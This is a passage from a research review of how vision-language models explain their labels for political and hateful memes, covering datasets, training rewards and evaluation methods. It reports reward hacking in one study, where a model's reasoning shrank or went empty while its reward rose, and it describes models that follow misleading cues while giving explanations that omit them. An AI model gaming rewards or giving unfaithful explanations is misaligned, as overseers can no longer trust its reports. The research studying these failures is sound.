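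The researchers expected the role and explanation tasks to help each other, but they tested only whether the role tasks improve explanations. When they removed the role tasks from a weaker version of the system, which used GPT-2 in place of T5, the explanation scores fell by about two points. The paper gives no role accuracy for a version trained without explanations, so LUMEN provides no evidence that learning to explain improves classification.

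### Explanations written from the answer

People wrote the explanations in ExHVV, and relying on human writers limits how large such a dataset can grow. *MemeIntel* (Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write its explanations instead. Its dataset, MemeXplain, adds explanations to the Arabic propaganda memes in ArMeme and to 11,040 English memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes collection.

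GPT-4o received each meme with its gold label and an instruction not to change the label. It had to describe the picture, paraphrase the text and explain in up to 100 words why these had led a person to choose that label. For the Arabic memes, it wrote one explanation in Arabic and one in English.

GPT-4o was therefore justifying a label it had been given. In one ArMeme example, a young man in American-flag headgear tells his father that he is officially coming, and the father, in traditional Arab dress, prays for his safe journey. The gold label is "propaganda", and the reference explanation is that the meme manipulates cultural identity and family feeling. A later model labelled the meme "not propaganda" and described it as a light-hearted family exchange, which is at least as convincing an explanation. If the gold label had been "not propaganda", GPT-4o would probably have written an explanation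 like the later model's.

Six native Arabic speakers fluent in English checked the explanations, and three people rated each one from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.64 to 4.74 for the Arabic explanations and 4.01 to 4.18 for the explanations of English memes. The English explanations of Arabic memes scored lower on two of the four criteria, averaging 3.81 for plausibility and 3.91 for faithfulness to the reasoning behind the label.

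These ratings are weaker evidence than they appear. The guidelines did not require annotators to agree with the label, so a persuasive defence of a wrong label could score well. Annotators also rated explanations only for test memes, and for ArMeme they rated only 200 of the English ones. Nobody seems to have systematically checked the training explanations, which cover more than 12,000 memes.

### Labels first, then explanations

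In *MemeIntel*, Kmainasi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2, a VLM with 11 billion parameters, to produce both the label and the explanation. They found that the two tasks interfere with each other. A label has one right answer, while an explanation has to be fluent and can take many forms. The difference in length probably adds to the problem, because the explanations average 70 to 94 words and a label is only a few. If training gives every word equal weight, the label has little influence.

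Their solution was to train in two stages:

total loss = label loss + W × explanation loss

In the first stage, W is 0, so the model learns only to label memes. In the second stage, W is 1, so the model learns to explain them while continuing to train on labelling.

| Training of Llama-3.2 | Hateful Memes, accuracy (%) | Hateful Memes, macro-F1 | ArMeme, accuracy (%) | ArMeme, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
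| Labels only | 77.7 | 0.748 | 68.0 | 0.452 |
| Labels and explanations, one stage | 75.9 | 0.745 | 68.2 | 0.257 |
| Labels and explanations, two stages | 79.9 | 0.792 | 72.1 | 0.536 |

Training a model on labels and explanations in a single stage badly hurt its performance on ArMeme's rarer labels. Its macro-F1 was 0.257, close to the 0.198 of a program that always answers "not propaganda". The model trained in two stages did better on every measure than the one trained only on labels.

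Kmainasi and colleagues warn against comparing the first row with the others because the training data differ. But that comparison shows whether explanations help, and the difference in data is part of what it tests. A more serious problem is that the two-stage model also had more training. They found that a lower learning rate and more passes through the data worked best in the second stage. A second stage with labels alone might have produced some of the same gain, but they don't report results for one.

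### Rewards for the model's own answers

In June 2026, Kmainasi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same two datasets. They used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which outputs private reasoning, then the label, then an explanation for the reader.

In a warm-up stage, the researchers trained the model to imitate worked answers containing the gold labels, the MemeXplain explanations, and reasoning by GPT-4.1, which had also been given the gold labels. They then used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is in the same family as HarmTrace's reinforcement learning. In both cases, the model writes several answers for each meme (16 for this model), and training favours those that score above the group's average. Two safeguards stop the model from changing too much at once or drifting too far from the warmed-up version.

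The score, or reward, is a weighted sum:

reward = 0.35 × format + 0.35 × label + 0.12 × similarity + 0.10 × reasoning length + 0.08 × explanation length

The format part rewards the right layout, and the label part rewards the right label. The similarity part is the explanation's METEOR score, which mainly measures how many words the explanation shares with the reference. The last two parts reward reasoning that is long enough and an explanation of about 100 words.

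In an invented example with four answers instead of 16, all four have the right format and suitable lengths, so each starts with 0.53.

| Answer | Label | Similarity | Reward | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.6 | 0.952 | +1.09 |
| B | correct | 0.3 | 0.916 | +0.90 |
| C | wrong | 0.5 | 0.590 | −0.90 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | 0.554 | −1.09 |

The average reward is 0.753 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.182. Answer A's signal is (0.952 − 0.753) / 0.182 = 1.09. Training makes A and B more likely and C less likely, even though C's explanation is closer to the reference than B's. A correct label adds 0.35 to the reward, while doubling an explanation's similarity to the reference from 0.3 to 0.6 adds only 0.036.

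Wording matters more once the model labels a meme correctly every time. Suppose four correctly labeled answers have similarities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Their rewards range only from 0.916 to 0.952, but dividing by the much smaller spread gives signals of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The top signal is stronger than in the first example, even though the answers differ only in wording. On memes that the model already labels reliably, training therefore pushes it to write more like GPT-4o.

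The researchers added the reward for reasoning length to prevent reward hacking, in which the model scored well without reasoning. In early runs on ArMeme, its answers became shorter while its reward kept rising, and its reasoning was sometimes empty. The length reward gives full marks for reasoning of at least a set length and progressively fewer below it. This kept the reasoning from collapsing, but it measures only length, so padding would score as well as a careful argument.

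### How much the rewards improved the labels

The June study reached 82.0% accuracy on Hateful Memes, up from 79.9% in *MemeIntel*, and a macro-F1 of 0.612 on ArMeme, up from 0.536. The accuracy gain amounts to about 42 more correct answers on the 2,000 Hateful Memes test items. The gains can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because the underlying model also changed, from Llama-3.2 to the newer Qwen3-VL. Comparisons within the June study are more informative.

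| Training of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Hateful Memes, accuracy (%) | ArMeme, accuracy (%) | ArMeme, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates labels and explanations | 77.0 | 64.2 | 0.43 |
| Also imitates finer labels and reasoning | 79.2 | 70.3 | 0.54 |
| GRPO without a warm-up | 76.8 | 70.9 | 0.33 |
| Full warm-up, then GRPO | 82.0 | 72.6 | 0.597 |
| Further GRPO on unlabelled memes | 81.8 | 72.8 | 0.612 |

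The finer labels name the group attacked and the type of attack, or the propaganda techniques used. With the full warm-up, GRPO raised accuracy on Hateful Memes by nearly 3 points and macro-F1 on ArMeme by almost 6. The macro-F1 gains on both datasets were statistically significant, but they come from a single training run. Without a warm-up, the model trained with GRPO did poorly on ArMeme's rarer labels.

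The last row comes from an attempt to train without human labels. The researchers chose 2,000 unlabelled memes on which the model's answers varied, then rewarded each answer that matched the majority of its 16 attempts at the same meme. Rewarding agreement can strengthen a bias that most of the answers share. The method gave the small gain on ArMeme described earlier, but on Hateful Memes, the share of hateful memes the model caught fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. It missed about 64 more hateful memes and raised about 59 fewer false alarms, so accuracy hardly changed.

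Whether explanations improved classification is less clear. The researchers trained a sister model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, on labels alone. It reached 78.0% on Hateful Memes, 4 points below the full method. On ArMeme, it was more accurate than the full method but had a slightly lower macro-F1. However, only the full method also used finer labels, reasoning examples and reinforcement learning, so explanations may not account for these differences. Dropping only the explanation rewards would isolate the effect, but the results don't include such a run.

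### Learning the background before judging

Even if a model has learned the format well, it may fail to explain a meme because it lacks the relevant history. In *Learn Before You Judge* (September 2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues therefore teach the model background knowledge first. Their method, ProKDA, gives the model one task at a time.

To prepare the material, GPT-4o receives a training meme with its gold label and the group it attacks, and writes one or two search queries for Wikipedia. With the results, it then answers three questions: what the text conveys, what the picture conveys, and what they mean together. Training has three stages:

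1. The model learns to produce the gold label, the attacked group and the background for each meme.
2. It learns to answer only whether a meme is hateful.
3. It practises on memes about which it is unsure. For the larger of the two models tested, these are memes where its preferred answer has a probability below 0.6. Training raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one, a method called direct preference optimization.

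The table shows the larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 Hateful Memes test items.

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4 |
| Explanation and label together | 72.0 |
| Background only (stage 1) | 74.7 |
| Labels only (stage 2) | 75.6 |
| Labels, then uncertain memes (stages 2 and 3) | 80.4 |
| Background, then labels (stages 1 and 2) | 81.9 |
| All three stages | 83.5 |

The second row shows the most direct test of adding explanations. Xu and colleagues trained the model to write the same background as an explanation before giving the label, and it scored 72.0%, 3.6 points lower than the model trained on labels alone. The same background helped when the model learned it in a separate stage, adding 6.3 points to label training alone and 3.1 points when the third stage was also included.

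The background stage's training examples also name the attacked group, which the label-only version never learns. Some of the gain may come from learning the group rather than from Wikipedia, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

Although the last two stages train only the yes-or-no answer, they didn't make the explanations worse. Three raters scored the explanations for soundness, giving them an average of 2.14 out of 5 before training, 3.51 after the first stage and 3.67 after the last.

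ProKDA's 83.5% isn't directly comparable with the 82.0% from June because the test sets have different shares of hateful memes: 50% of 1,000 in ProKDA's and 37.5% of 2,000 in the other. Always answering "not hateful" would score 50% on ProKDA's test set and 62.5% on the other.

ProKDA uses Wikipedia only to prepare its training material, and during testing the model receives just the meme. This is a drawback for political memes, because the model would have no new information about a politician who became known after training. DISARM searches the web for each meme, so it can find such information, although its search may also return something irrelevant.

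### Before or after the label?

Each word a language model writes can depend only on the input and the words before it. An explanation written before the label can therefore make the label more or less accurate. When the label comes first, the explanation can improve labelling only through what the model learned in training. Putting the label first saves time when nobody needs the explanation, because the software can stop after the label.

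In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how models perform when they explain a meme before labelling it. They measured Qwen2.5-VL-7B's macro-F1 on Hateful Memes, the misogyny dataset MAMI, and PrideMM, a collection of memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement.

| Training and order | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, answers directly | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
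| Labels only, asked to explain first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Standard GRPO, explains first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM, explains first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| RA-HMD, an earlier system that answers directly | 80.2 | 81.0 | 77.8 |

The first two rows both use training on labels alone, so comparing them shows the effect of explaining first most clearly. It lowered scores by half a point on Hateful Memes, about 5 points on MAMI and about 7 on PrideMM. Mei and colleagues found that the explanations often named the wrong target or type of attack, which led the model to a wrong label. Standard GRPO recovered some of the lost points on MAMI and PrideMM. Mei and colleagues argue that a reward for a correct yes or no gives the model too little information about what was wrong with its reasoning.

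Their own method imitates the training of human moderators. The model first studies a policy manual that defines the types of attack and target. It then practises naming these with GRPO, first alone and then mixed with yes-or-no questions. It also gets a bonus based on how confident it is in its answer after explaining, and on whether that answer is right. At 99% confidence, a right answer gets the full bonus of 0.2 and a wrong one loses 0.05. A wrong answer at only 80% confidence still gets the full bonus, but misses the larger reward for being correct. On Hateful Memes, adding the manual raised macro-F1 from 74.5 to 75.8, adding the order of practice raised it to 78.4, and adding the bonus raised it to 81.1.

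None of these steps uses human-written explanations. When Mei and colleagues used such explanations instead of the manual for the warm-up, the final score was 79.2, well above the 73.5 from a warm-up on yes-or-no labels but about the same as the 78.9 from finer labels without the manual. Explanations may help partly because they identify whom a meme attacks and how, and finer labels can provide this information with less effort.

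ExPO-HM shows that a model can explain a meme before labeling it and still label it well. It doesn't show that explaining first is better, because its lead over RA-HMD, which answers directly, is only about a point on each dataset, and RA-HMD also differs in that it looks up similar memes.

In the June 2026 method, the model reasons before it gives a label and explains the label afterward. Kmainasi and colleagues also tested reasoning without any training on the memes, by prompting nine models with and without an instruction to reason first. Reasoning raised the average macro-F1 by 0.022 on Hateful Memes and by 0.079 on ArMeme. Some of the ArMeme gain came from models that had barely worked without reasoning, such as a version of Llama that had answered "not a meme" about 95% of the time. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 on ArMeme fell from 0.350 to 0.290 when it reasoned first.

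The June method's reward also doesn't measure whether the private reasoning and the public explanation agree. The model could choose a label because it recognised a face, then write an explanation about the caption, and still receive full credit for the label and a high similarity score. Putting the explanation first lets the stated reasons influence the label but doesn't guarantee that they do.

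## Does a high explanation score mean the model understood the meme?

A high score often doesn't mean the model understood the meme. The oldest scores measure how closely an explanation's wording matches a human-written one, so a model can get a fair score while naming the wrong person. Newer tests check separately whether a model can correctly identify the people in a meme, the background and the point. Even an explanation that people find convincing may not describe how the model produced its label, and nobody appears to have tested this on political memes.

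### Counting shared words

BLEU and ROUGE, metrics from translation and summarisation research, count the words a model's explanation shares with a reference explanation. BLEU-1 is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the model's explanation is shorter than the reference. BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 also count matching runs of two, three and four words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both explanations, and combines precision and recall as F1 does.

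Suppose the reference is "The senator is portrayed as corrupt".

| Model's explanation | Correct? | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senator is portrayed as honest | No | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The meme accuses the senator of taking bribes | Yes | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The first explanation reverses the meme's meaning, but five of its six words match the reference. The second is correct but shares only "the" and "senator" with the reference.

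BERTScore is designed to give credit for paraphrases. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other sentence and averages the similarities. This should raise the second explanation's score, because "bribes" is close in meaning to "corrupt", but it penalises the first very little. Even if "honest" and "corrupt" had a similarity of only 0.4, with the other five words matching perfectly, the average would be (5 × 1 + 0.4) / 6 = 0.90. The actual similarity between the two words is probably higher, since opposites tend to occur in the same kinds of sentence.

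### Scores on ExHVV

These weaknesses matter a lot for ExHVV because its guidelines suggest a fixed sentence pattern and many of its explanations contain "is portrayed as". Sharma and colleagues compared LUMEN with systems that used only the picture, only the text, or both.

| System | BLEU-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Best image-only system | 0.504 | 0.890 |
| Best text-only system | 0.509 | 0.892 |
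| LUMEN | 0.578 | 0.902 |

The image-only system scores almost the same as the text-only one, although a picture alone rarely reveals what a meme accuses someone of. For the meme that praises Hajia Farouq Sadiya, the image-only system generated "african american people are portrayed as being oppressed", which has the wrong people and the wrong role. For a meme about Genovia's handling of COVID-19, it generated an explanation that "covidiot" is glorified as a safety measure.

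A system can average near 0.5 while making many errors of this kind. If the reference is "Donald Trump is portrayed as being racist" and the model writes "Joe Biden is portrayed as being corrupt", four of the seven words match. The model's sentence has the wrong person and the wrong accusation, but its BLEU-1 score is 0.57, about the same as LUMEN's average. The unfinished sentence "Donald Trump is portrayed as being" scores 0.85, because all six of its words match and it is penalized only for being one word short.

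Real references vary more than this, so a fixed sentence would score lower across the whole dataset. That score would be the baseline for judging the others, like the macro-F1 of a program that always answers "other", but Sharma and colleagues don't report it. Without it, the image-only system's 0.504 could mean that it understood a fair number of memes or that it had mainly learned the sentence pattern and the most common names. The published outputs suggest the second explanation.

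LUMEN's seven-point lead in BLEU-1 is also hard to interpret, because some of it may come from the prompt, which names the entity and its role. LUMEN can copy the name and choose a verb that suits a hero or a villain. The other systems apparently weren't given this information. For the Genovia meme, the text-only system wrote about Boris Johnson.

LUMEN did poorly on translation edit rate, which counts the changes needed to turn the model's sentence into the reference, per word of the reference, so lower is better. Its rate was 0.907, the worst of the four systems compared, while the text-only system's was 0.874. Sharma and colleagues suggest that LUMEN's extra edits could reflect novelty and creativity. That is possible, but by the same reasoning its high overlap scores would be a sign that it is unoriginal. Human ratings would help decide between these interpretations.

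An explanation can also match its reference when both leave out the joke. Genovia is the fictional country in *The Princess Diaries*, which is presumably why the meme is funny. Both reference explanations praise its leadership or its handling of the pandemic, and LUMEN's output praises it for being proactive. None of the three mentions that the country doesn't exist.

### LUMEN's 98% accuracy on roles

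LUMEN's validation accuracy of up to 98% on roles means very little if its prompts contained the gold roles, and they almost certainly did. According to the paper, each sample's own values fill the prompt's entity and role slots, and the method has no step for predicting a role instead.

The answer may also have leaked through the human-written reference explanations. During training, T5, the part of LUMEN that writes explanations, predicts each word of the reference from the words before it. The role classifier uses the numbers T5 computes in the process. If the validation runs used the same procedure, the classifier had information from phrases such as "is glorified for", which nearly give away the role.

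For comparison, always answering "villain" would be right for 295 of the 468 validation entities, or 63%. The code that Sharma and colleagues released should show what the validation prompts contained. Researchers could test directly whether LUMEN copies the role from the prompt by putting a wrong role there and checking whether LUMEN predicts it.

### Checklists for each part of an explanation

A checklist avoids the wording problem. For the senator meme, one item might be "The response states that the meme accuses the senator of corruption". The explanation about bribes passes this item, and the one with "honest" fails it.

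*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists of this kind to grade 26 VLMs on 1,253 Chinese and English memes. A person wrote a reference explanation for each meme, and Gemini-3.1-Pro turned it into about 12 yes-or-no items in four groups. The table gives made-up example items for the meme that compares Trump with Lincoln, Kennedy and Obama, which isn't in the dataset. It also shows the share of MemeBench responses that passed every item in each group.

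| Group | Possible item for the Lincoln meme | People (%) | Gemini-3.1-Pro (%) | GPT-5.6-Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Describes the four men | 97.0 | 92.3 | 72.5 |
| Identity | Names all four | 94.0 | 74.6 | 58.7 |
| Knowledge | Explains that Lincoln's name stands for presidential greatness | 90.0 | 69.7 | 55.1 |
| Reasoning | Explains that the contrast makes Trump look unworthy | 91.0 | 76.7 | 60.7 |
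| All four groups | | 83.0 | 60.3 | 40.9 |

The models are better at describing a picture than at supplying the background knowledge a viewer needs to understand it. Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best of them, scores within five points of people on visual items but about 20 points behind on identity and knowledge. The human scores come from two people who explained a representative sample of 150 memes. Both were bilingual and familiar with meme culture, so a random member of the public would probably do worse. The test dates from July 2026, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

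Scoring knowledge and reasoning separately also shows that a model can reach the right interpretation without the background. About 11% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's responses passed the reasoning items but failed at least one knowledge item. The model may have worked out the joke from the picture and caption, or the knowledge checklist may have included more background than a viewer needs. The opposite failure was rarer. Across the 26 models, a median of 2.2% of responses identified the entities and gave the background but misread the meme.

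An overall score can rise while some aspects of the explanations get worse. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-235B web search results and entries from a database of cultural figures, its share of fully correct explanations rose from 14.5% to 19.7%, but the share passing the visual items fell by 9 percentage points. Based on the reported rates, the extra information corrected about 99 explanations and introduced errors into about 33 that had been correct.

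Two other models, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.1, grade the responses, and a response gets credit for an item only when both agree that it passes. Wang and colleagues compared these grades with human labels on 150 responses. The paired judges and the human labels agreed on whether a response passed every item with a kappa of 0.81, close to the 0.84 between two people. Kappa was highest for identity (0.88), where the judges only have to look for a name, and lower for reasoning (0.77).

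Gemini-3.1-Pro came first, but it also helped to write the checklists and judged the answers, which could bias the result. Generous scoring of its own answers doesn't explain its lead, because GPT-5.1 also ranks it first when judging alone, and gives it a higher score (72.7%) than Gemini-3.1-Pro gives itself (62.8%). A checklist in its own words could still raise its score a little.

Most memes in MemeBench are about anime, games and online subcultures. Only 68 fall under "public life", the category closest to politics. Gemini-3.1-Pro fully explained 75% of these, compared with 52% of the memes about anime, comics and games, perhaps because public figures appear more often in its training data. With so few memes, the 75% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

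### Questions with no right answer on offer

Software can check the answers to multiple-choice questions, so they need no judge. *MemeQA* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,031 such questions about the 950 political and social memes that Dimitrov and colleagues had labelled for propaganda techniques. Five trained annotators first explained in writing how they worked out each meme's meaning, covering the picture, the necessary background and the author's intent. The researchers turned these explanations into questions, used AI models to write harder wrong options, and discarded the 12% of questions on which a second person disagreed with the answer. They also removed questions that a text-only language model could answer without seeing the meme.

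| Question about | GPT-4o, no training (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on MemeQA (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important details in the picture | 73.6 | 94.4 | 93.1 |
| Whom the meme targets | 55.7 | 54.5 | 65.3 |
| Its sentiment towards a target | 63.9 | 59.2 | 87.0 |
| What it does to a target, such as criticise | 59.1 | 60.2 | 92.0 |
| Its overall intent | 59.6 | 85.1 | 97.9 |

After training, Qwen2-VL chose the right intent 85% of the time but the right sentiment towards a target only 59%. The intent of a political meme is usually to praise or attack someone, so a model that understood the intent should usually get the sentiment right too. Qwen2-VL may instead have learned to recognise how a correct description of intent is usually phrased. However, the intent score is fairly uncertain because it is based on about 47 test questions. All the models in this test date from 2024 or earlier.

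A second version of MemeQA makes it harder to succeed by picking the most plausible option. "None of the above" replaces the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in most of the others. When it replaced the right answer, the trained Qwen2-VL's accuracy on questions with a single answer fell from 95.9% to 67.6%. When it replaced a wrong one, accuracy barely changed (77.3% to 77.2%). The two groups of questions weren't equally hard before the change, which is odd if the researchers chose them at random, but the 28-point fall within the first group is still large. So in many cases the model had picked the best available option without being able to tell whether it was right.

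Its mistakes resemble the senator example. When the correct combination of target and action was not among the options, it tended to choose one with the right target and the wrong attitude. It also chose wrong statements of background knowledge that sounded confident over correct ones with cautious wording, such as "many believe".

*M-QUEST* (De Giorgis, Chen and Ilievski, 2026) pairs a question about whether a meme is toxic with one about why, and always includes "None of the others" as an option. A VLM wrote the questions and answers, and people accepted both the toxicity question and its proposed answer for only 307 of 1,000 memes. A benchmark without this human check would mark many sensible answers wrong.

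### Judging from several viewpoints

Both checklists and multiple-choice questions assume that a meme has one correct reading. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to allow for different audiences in *MemeArena*. They took 750 harmful memes, 250 of them from HarMeme, and had GPT-4o invent three viewers for each: one with a highly relevant background, one with a moderately relevant background, and one who comes across the meme by chance. Fifteen VLMs then explained the meme's harmfulness to each viewer. In a meme where Trump questions official mask advice, a policy expert might see health advice being politicised, while someone who doesn't follow politics might see only a joke that plays down the pandemic.

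Four of the 15 models also served as judges. They first merged the explanations into a guideline for each meme, taking turns to add points that earlier drafts had missed. Using the guideline, they then compared two models' explanations at a time for accuracy, relevance, factual correctness, brevity and following instructions. The wins and losses produce Elo ratings, as in chess:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

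Gemini 2 came first with 1,448 points and Qwen2.5-VL-32B second with 1,308. The 140-point difference means judges would prefer Gemini 2's explanation about 69% of the time.

The judges agreed closely with one another. Their rankings scored 0.98 on average, where 1 means a perfect match with the panel's joint ranking, but by the paper's formula a random order of 15 models would average about 0.81. The judges agreed much less with human experts. The panel's vote matched the experts' choice 68% of the time, and individual judges matched it 64% to 72% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Because this test had only 50 comparisons, the panel's true rate could plausibly be from 54% to 79%. Judges trained on similar data can share the same preferences, so agreement among them is poor evidence that they are right.

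The guidelines did reduce one bias. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged explanations using its own as the reference, it ranked itself higher and Gemini 2 lower than the full panel did.

MemeArena's ranking also differs sharply from the ranking on HarMeme, which tests whether models can tell harmful memes from harmless ones. Gemini 2 was the best at explaining harm in MemeArena but came 14th of 15 on HarMeme, with an accuracy of 61%. GPT-4o came first on HarMeme, at 72%, but sixth in MemeArena. Chen and colleagues suggest that the HarMeme results may reflect test memes in the models' training data, or a need for more careful reasoning on this dataset. Another likely reason is that MemeArena includes only harmful memes, so a model that finds harm everywhere would not be penalised there but would mislabel many harmless memes in HarMeme. Gemini 2 did well on the other two labelling tests, so the contrast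 doesn't hold for labelling in general.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

All of these methods grade the explanation against the meme or against what people think of it, so they measure whether the explanation is plausible. They don't measure whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer. Suppose a VLM labels a senator a villain because memes in its training data usually attack her, but explains, correctly, that the caption calls her a crook. The explanation would pass every item on a checklist and still be unfaithful. A moderator who relied on it would be surprised when the model labelled her a villain in a meme that praises her.

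Researchers don't always use "faithful" in this sense. Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, call an explanation faithful when the meme's picture or text supports everything in it. They tested eight VLMs on irony, metaphor and other figurative meaning, partly with political memes from 4chan, and had two people rate the explanations for 90 memes. Some correct labels came with explanations that described things not in the picture or read too much into it. The models also tended to find figurative meaning where there was none. These findings help assess how plausible the explanations are, but an explanation can be fully supported by the meme and still leave out the model's real reason for choosing the label.

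### Changing the cue to see if the answer changes

An explanation that cites a particular cue implies a prediction: without that cue, the model should answer differently. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test such predictions on 120 pairs of everyday photographs and questions:

1. The VLM answers a question about a photograph and then explains its answer.
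2. A language model picks out the visual details that the explanation relies on.
3. An image editor changes one of these details and leaves the rest alone.
4. The VLM answers and explains again, and a judge model decides whether both the answer and the explanation reflect the change. The detail scores 1 if both do and 0 otherwise.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score of the five models, at 0.674, and Llama 3.2 had the lowest, at 0.435.

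A failure doesn't always mean the explanation was unfaithful. If a model answers "doctor" and cites a stethoscope, and the editor replaces the stethoscope with headphones, the model may still answer "doctor" because the man is wearing a white coat. The stethoscope could still have been part of the reason for its first answer. The score also depends on which model picks out the details and judges the answers. When Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-235B instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro for both tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 0.674 to 0.555, which would eliminate its lead over the second-best model.

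The opposite approach is to add a misleading cue and check whether the explanation mentions relying on it. *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, November 2026) tested this by asking VLMs about the colours of polygons. Marks on the image, with or without a written hint, suggested a wrong answer. The table covers 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly without a cue.

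| Misleading cue | Followed the cue | Followed it without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks on the image and a written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

When the model is given both cues, the written hint and the marks, its explanations look far more honest, but its answers are slightly worse. The explanations are also less complete than they seem. Of the 49 wrong answers, 35 came with an explanation that mentioned the hint but not the marks. In a matched set of 40 scenes, asking the model to list its evidence and acknowledge any cues eliminated wrong answers that acknowledged no cue, but the model still followed the cues in 39 scenes.

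Newer models may be less influenced by such cues. Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in 8 of 48 scenes and mentioned them in 6 of those 8. When given both cues, it followed them in 24 scenes and mentioned at least one cue every time.

Memes could produce the same pattern, because they combine a picture with words that are easy to quote. The polygon results give reason to suspect this, but they can't show how often it happens with memes.

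### No test on political memes yet

No study published by late 2026 appears to have altered the cue a model cites in explaining a political meme and then checked whether the model's label changes. Zhou and colleagues came closest, by removing all the text or the whole picture from memes. Accuracy generally fell, so the models were using both. But Zhou and colleagues didn't choose what to remove based on what each explanation cited, so their results can't show whether a particular explanation was faithful.

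HarmTrace already has some of the necessary material, because its models have to mark where a meme refers to its target. Researchers could edit what a model marks and ask it again. They would also need a control, because any edit might disturb the model. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), which tests VLMs on objects in photographs, measures a model's reliance on a cue by subtracting one error rate from another:

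reliance = errors after a misleading edit − errors after a matched edit that doesn't mislead

For example, the misleading edit might paste in a sentence denying that an object is present, and the control a sentence confirming it.

Researchers could take memes that call a senator a crook and replace "crook" with "lawyer". As a control, they could instead change a word unrelated to the accusation. If the first edit changed the model's label in 60% of the memes and the second in 15%, the word cited in the explanation would account for about 45 percentage points. Researchers could then restore the original caption and replace the senator's face and name with those of an unfamiliar politician. If the model no longer labeled the politician a "villain", it would have been relying on the senator's reputation, even if its explanation cited something else.

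Memes are harder to edit for a fair test than drawings of polygons or photographs of everyday scenes. Changing one word can destroy a joke or turn an attack into praise, and a new face can make a caption meaningless. People would therefore have to relabel the edited memes so that researchers could tell whether a model's answer didn't depend on the reason it gave or correctly reflected a change in meaning.

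## Do the scores hold for new memes, other countries and both political sides?

Models often score much lower on memes from datasets they weren't trained on. In results that *Read as You See* compiles, a system classified 92% of Harm-P's test memes correctly after training on Harm-P, but only 67% after training on other memes. Models partly learn whom a dataset's memes attack and how its annotators apply the labels, and neither is likely to carry over to a new election or another country. It is less clear whether models treat the political left and right alike, because the main datasets were not designed to test this.

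### Guessing from the name

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model predict a dataset's labels without understanding the meme. In memes labelled by role, the obvious shortcut is the entity's name. A few names, such as Donald Trump and the two main US parties, recur in HVVMemes, mostly labelled "villain" or "other". For these names, a model that ignores the rest of the meme can narrow its answer to two likely labels.

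*DISARM* reports similar repetition in its version of the US politics memes, where Joe Biden and Trump are common in both harmful and harmless references. The paper warns that a few prominent keywords could bias a system. The guidelines for HarMeme may have added to the problem, because Pramanick and colleagues told annotators that a harmful meme typically attacks celebrities or well-known organisations.

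A name-only baseline would show how well a program can score from names alone. It gives each entity the role that its name had most often in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a politician is a villain in 55 of 100 test memes, "other" in 40 and a hero in 5. A baseline that always answers "villain" for that name gets 55 right. If a VLM that sees the memes gets 62 right, it gives only seven more correct answers than the baseline.

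Researchers could ask a model that was not trained on the dataset to guess which role a meme gives Donald Trump, without showing it the meme. If its guesses matched the gold labels almost as often as its answers do when it sees the meme, its score would mostly reflect Trump's reputation.

None of the 2022 competition entries that Sharma and colleagues describe used names alone, so the ranking doesn't show how well a system would do with only names. The closest evidence is DISARM's test on unfamiliar entities. All the systems did worse on that test, but it covered only whether a meme attacks someone.

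Models can also use layout as a shortcut. *FigMemes* (Liu, Geigle and colleagues, 2022) labelled memes from 4chan's politics board for six kinds of figurative language, including irony, metaphor and contrast. Most of the training memes labelled "contrast" have two panels side by side. The researchers checked ten mistakes that their best image-and-text system made on this label, and nine probably came from relying on the layout. Yet the system scored highest on "contrast", with an F1 of 57 compared with an average of 47. The shortcut probably helped more often than it hurt, so the researchers could not have detected it from the score alone.

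### Harm labels and Donald Trump

An appendix to *Read as You See* describes the labels on HarMeme's COVID-19 memes as "highly biased" towards treating certain memes as harmful, particularly those that may damage Trump's public image. The remark does not cover the US politics memes in Harm-P. The appendix gives no counts, such as how often annotators labelled mockery of Trump harmful compared with mockery of other politicians.

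The paper's experiments offer some indirect support. Its method, U-CoT+, has a small VLM describe the meme, partly by answering questions such as whether Trump or Biden is in the picture. A text-only language model then judges the description using written guidelines. The guidelines for HarMeme list typical attacks on particular politicians, and suggest that jokes about the virus might be harmless if they involve no politician or celebrity.

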